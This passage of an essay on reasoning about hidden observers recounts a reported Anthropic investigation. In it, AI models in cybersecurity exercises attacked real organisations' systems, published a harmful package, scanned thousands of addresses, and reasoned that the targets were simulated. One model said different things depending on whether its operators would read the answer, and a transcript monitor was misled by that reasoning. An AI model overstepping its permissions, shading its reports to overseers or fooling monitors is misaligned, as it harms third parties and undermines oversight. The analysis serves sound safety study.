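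Wang and colleagues found no significant difference between types of behaviour, which counts against the idea that eyes discourage bad behaviour but don't make people more generous. The reviews may disagree partly because they included different experiments. Dear and colleagues also compare their 35% reduction with a 16% reduction in crime from security cameras. The two figures probably aren't comparable, because one comes from experiments with an average of about 136 people and the other from crime, and it would be strange if a photograph deterred people twice as well as a camera that could identify them.

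Writing about the work for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, Northover gives another reason for doubt. Many experiments found an effect only under certain conditions, and those conditions differed from study to study. In one study the eyes affected men but not women. In another they worked only when few people were around, and in yet another only when many were. Her reviews didn't test these conditions, so some of these effects may be real, but a researcher who checks enough subgroups will usually find an apparent effect in one of them.

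Several newer attempts to find the effect have failed. Koornneef, Dariel and colleagues (2018), in *Surveillance cues do not enhance altruistic behavior among anonymous strangers*, found none in a field study, and *No evidence that a range of artificial monitoring cues influence online donations* reports none for online gifts to charity. Rotella, Sparks and colleagues (2021), in *No effect of ‘watching eyes’*, also found none. Their result carries particular weight because two of the researchers, Sparks and Barclay, had reported in 2013 that eyes made people more generous for a short time. But *Imagined eye cue increased altruistic behavior toward charity instead of stranger* did find an effect on giving to charity, though not on giving to strangers.

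People who know that a real person is watching do tend to be more generous and helpful, as Northover notes. But if pictures of eyes have any effect on average, it is probably much smaller than the one in the coffee room. The mistake also did little harm there, because people who paid because of the photograph lost only the money they already owed for a drink.

### Taking a real target for a test

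The opposite mistake is to believe that a real situation is only a test, in which somebody will score the result but nobody can get hurt. AI models made this mistake in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026).

The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice computer and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told them that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. But they could reach the internet, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the company that built the exercises. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had got into a real organisation's systems. Three organisations were affected, one of them in four runs.

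The models were right that they were taking a test. The exercise and its score were real, and the models kept trying to complete the task that Anthropic had set. But they wrongly inferred that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. "Is this a test?" was a poor question for them to ask, because the targets were real even though the answer was yes.

The three models handled the evidence differently. Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company whose name nearly matched that of its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on, and in some runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise.

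Claude Mythos 5 was preparing to publish a harmful software package in a public registry. It noticed that if the registry was real, publishing the package would be an attack on real people and "NOT okay", but then it convinced itself that the scene was staged. It didn't recognise the organisations vouching for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the correct date on the computers' clocks, 2026, as a sign of staging. It published the package, and 15 real systems ran it. When automated security scanners began to install the package, it decided that they were scripted characters in the exercise.

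The third model, an internal research model, lost contact with its practice target partway through and searched for others. It broke into a real company's systems, then realised the company was not part of the exercise and stopped without being asked.

In July, Anthropic thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. In its view, the models had attacked real systems because they believed what they had been told. The newest of the three models had also behaved best, which gave Anthropic some cautious optimism.

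### Biased reasoning

Anthropic later took back much of this explanation. In an assessment it updated on 10 September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what the models said they believed. It also disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, which its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to give up when its target became unreachable, but the command for ending the exercise didn't work. The model tried to give up seven more times during the run and also got into a third party's systems.

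The assessment describes two faults. One is recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The other is biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

To look for biased reasoning, researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from its run in isolation. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only about 1% of incoming evidence as a sign of the real internet. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% in isolation and 31% while it was trying to work out where it was.

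This comparison probably exaggerates the bias. The copies hadn't seen the instructions saying everything was simulated, and a good simulation would produce evidence that looked real. Someone who knows she is on a film set can reasonably treat a policeman there differently from one she meets in the street. The researchers also asked the copies directly whether each piece of evidence was real, whereas Mythos 5 often didn't consider the question during its run.

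The results of other experiments are harder to explain as an honest mistake. The researchers replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, stronger signs that the target was real increased the share of replays in which it said this might be so from about 11% to 88%. But it went ahead in about 45% of replays regardless of the evidence, so its stated belief doesn't seem to have been what made it go ahead.

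Telling it outright that the target was on the public internet and wasn't a replica did stop it from using its original route, but in 22% of replays it still looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. It behaved as though it needed to be certain that the target was real before stopping.

Its stated beliefs also changed suspiciously. When researchers interrupted copies of the run and asked whether its actions might affect real systems, it admitted this up to about 88% of the time shortly after choosing its plan. By the time it published the package, after seeing much more evidence, it almost never did. It was also about twice as likely to admit possible harm when told that the operators wouldn't read its answer (27% against 13%), so what it said about the test depended partly on who it thought would read it. Anthropic found some hints in the model's internal activity that it had doubts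 it never expressed, but calls them inconclusive.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It already thought the company was real, so more evidence of this made almost no difference. Its behavior depended on whether it thought it had permission. It acted against the company in about 69% of unaltered replays, but in about 23% when a notice said that access was forbidden, and never after an explicit instruction from the operator. When researchers asked who had given it permission, it admitted every time that nobody had.

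The internal research model's behavior now looks less reassuring than it did in July. When researchers replayed its run from the point where it had backed off, it backed off again within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had followed a more typical path, Anthropic might have reported three models that carried on.

Training may have encouraged this kind of mistake. Many of Anthropic's training environments are simulations, so a model that is unsure where it is has some reason to guess that it is in one. In one training task, Mythos 5 needed to buy a ticket and had access only to a colleague's credit card. It recognised that using the card might be financial misuse, but used it because this was "a sandbox anyway". That guess was correct, and training in simulations can't teach a model what happens when such a guess is wrong unless the developers penalise the act itself.

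The belief can also mislead a real observer. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, an AI model that reviews transcripts for dangerous behaviour, would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions, apparently because it accepted Mythos 5's claim that nothing was real. When the researchers removed Mythos 5's reasoning, leaving only what it had done and seen, the monitor flagged about half.

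It is difficult to test whether newer models have improved. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after saying, correctly, that the situation was simulated. These results could come from a model that would never hurt a real person, or from one that would call any situation a simulation as an excuse to proceed.

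### How much doubt is enough to stop

Suppose going ahead is worth 1 if the target is simulated and −1,000 if it is real, while stopping is worth 0 either way. By the break-even formula, the model should stop if its credence r that the target is real is above 1/1001.

Researchers paused a copy of a Mythos 5 run and asked the model for the probability that its target was real. It gave 5%. When they asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. If going ahead gains 1 when the target is fake and loses 1,000 when it is real, its expected value is 0.95 − 50 = −49.05 at 5% and 0.99 − 10 = −9.01 at 1%. Even at 1%, going ahead makes sense only if the harm is less than 99 times the gain.

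The model also wrote that its next step, registering an account, wasn't harmful in itself and that it would stop if it met a genuine identity check. That is fair for a single step, but in the original run the model took one such step after another until it had published the package.

The threshold of 1/1001 is the same as for a chooser who might be simulated in Newcomb's problem, but here it favours the opposite assumption. A causalist facing Newcomb's problem should take one box if there is a 0.2% chance that she is simulated, while a model in a security exercise should stop if there is a 0.2% chance that its target is real.

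If models stopped whenever there was a slight chance that the target was real, though, nobody could run these exercises. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. A model that started from that figure and had seen nothing unusual should continue, because its credence that the target was real would be well below the 1/1001 threshold. (The internet was probably accessible in more than six runs, since a model could have access and attack nobody.) It should stop after seeing evidence about 24 times likelier with a real target than with a simulated one. One convincing website might not be enough, because designers add realistic details. Access to one working site after another across the internet should be enough, because hardly anyone would build all that for an exercise.

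The calculation changes if the model can ask the operators whether the target is simulated. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.1 and always gets a correct answer, and the model then goes ahead only if the target is simulated. Asking is better than going ahead when r is above 0.0001 and better than stopping when r is below 0.9, so the model should ask whenever r is between those two values.

The models in these incidents had no easy way to stop. Researchers gave the internal research model new instructions that let it end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it could justify stopping. When they replayed the task from just after the practice target disappeared, the model quit within four turns every time. Without this option, it had scanned thousands of addresses. A bias towards calling everything simulated does less damage when a model has an acceptable alternative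 to continuing.

### Choices that are best either way

Sometimes a reasoner doesn't need to know whether there is an observer, because the same act is best either way. In the break-even formula, C is then zero or negative, and no credence in an observer is too low to justify the act. For example, a passenger who already has a season ticket gains nothing by working out whether the two people near the doors are inspectors, because being wrong would do her no harm.

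A coffee drinker who wants to pay what she owes is in the same position, and will pay whether she sees a picture of flowers or of eyes. Rotella and colleagues mention some evidence that people who are generally more helpful and generous respond less to signs of an observer. We would expect this if many of them were already doing what an observer would want.

This is the sure-thing principle again. Like dominance, it is reliable only if her choice doesn't affect whether the observer is there. That condition might fail if, for example, a transport operator sends inspectors to a line because many people ride it without tickets.

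A reasoner can choose correctly whether or not the observer is there when the observer rewards something she already has enough reason to do. A causalist facing a statistical predictor can do this, since she takes both boxes whether or not the predictor works. An evidentialist can't, because she should take one box if the predictor is accurate and both if it isn't. Someone asked for money by Pascal's mugger or Omega can't either, because paying makes sense only if the offer is genuine. If two possible observers reward opposite acts, no single act can satisfy both.

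An act has to be the best one both with and without an observer, and behaving the same way in both cases doesn't guarantee that. A model that refused every security exercise would be consistent, but its developers would never learn what it could do and might release it without the safeguards it needed.

Developers can sometimes arrange for such an act to exist. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents said which systems the model was allowed to attack. If a prompt lists the permitted systems, and the designers have checked that they are simulated and contain the solution, a model can attack only those. It then loses nothing in the exercise and does no harm if someone has left the internet connected, so it doesn't need to decide whether the rest of the internet is real.

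However, the effect of an instruction can fade within a few turns. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when researchers reminded it of its limits immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. If the exercise can't be solved within the limits, a model that cares only about its score also still has a reason to go outside them.

Anthropic has tried to change that incentive by making some training tasks impossible and rewarding the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because it worried that they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake. In a later comparison, a version trained on more of these tasks had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning, on a scale from 1 (best) to 10 (worst), while the released Mythos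 5 scored 4. The scenarios were simulated, so the comparison doesn't directly show how the retrained version would treat a real target.
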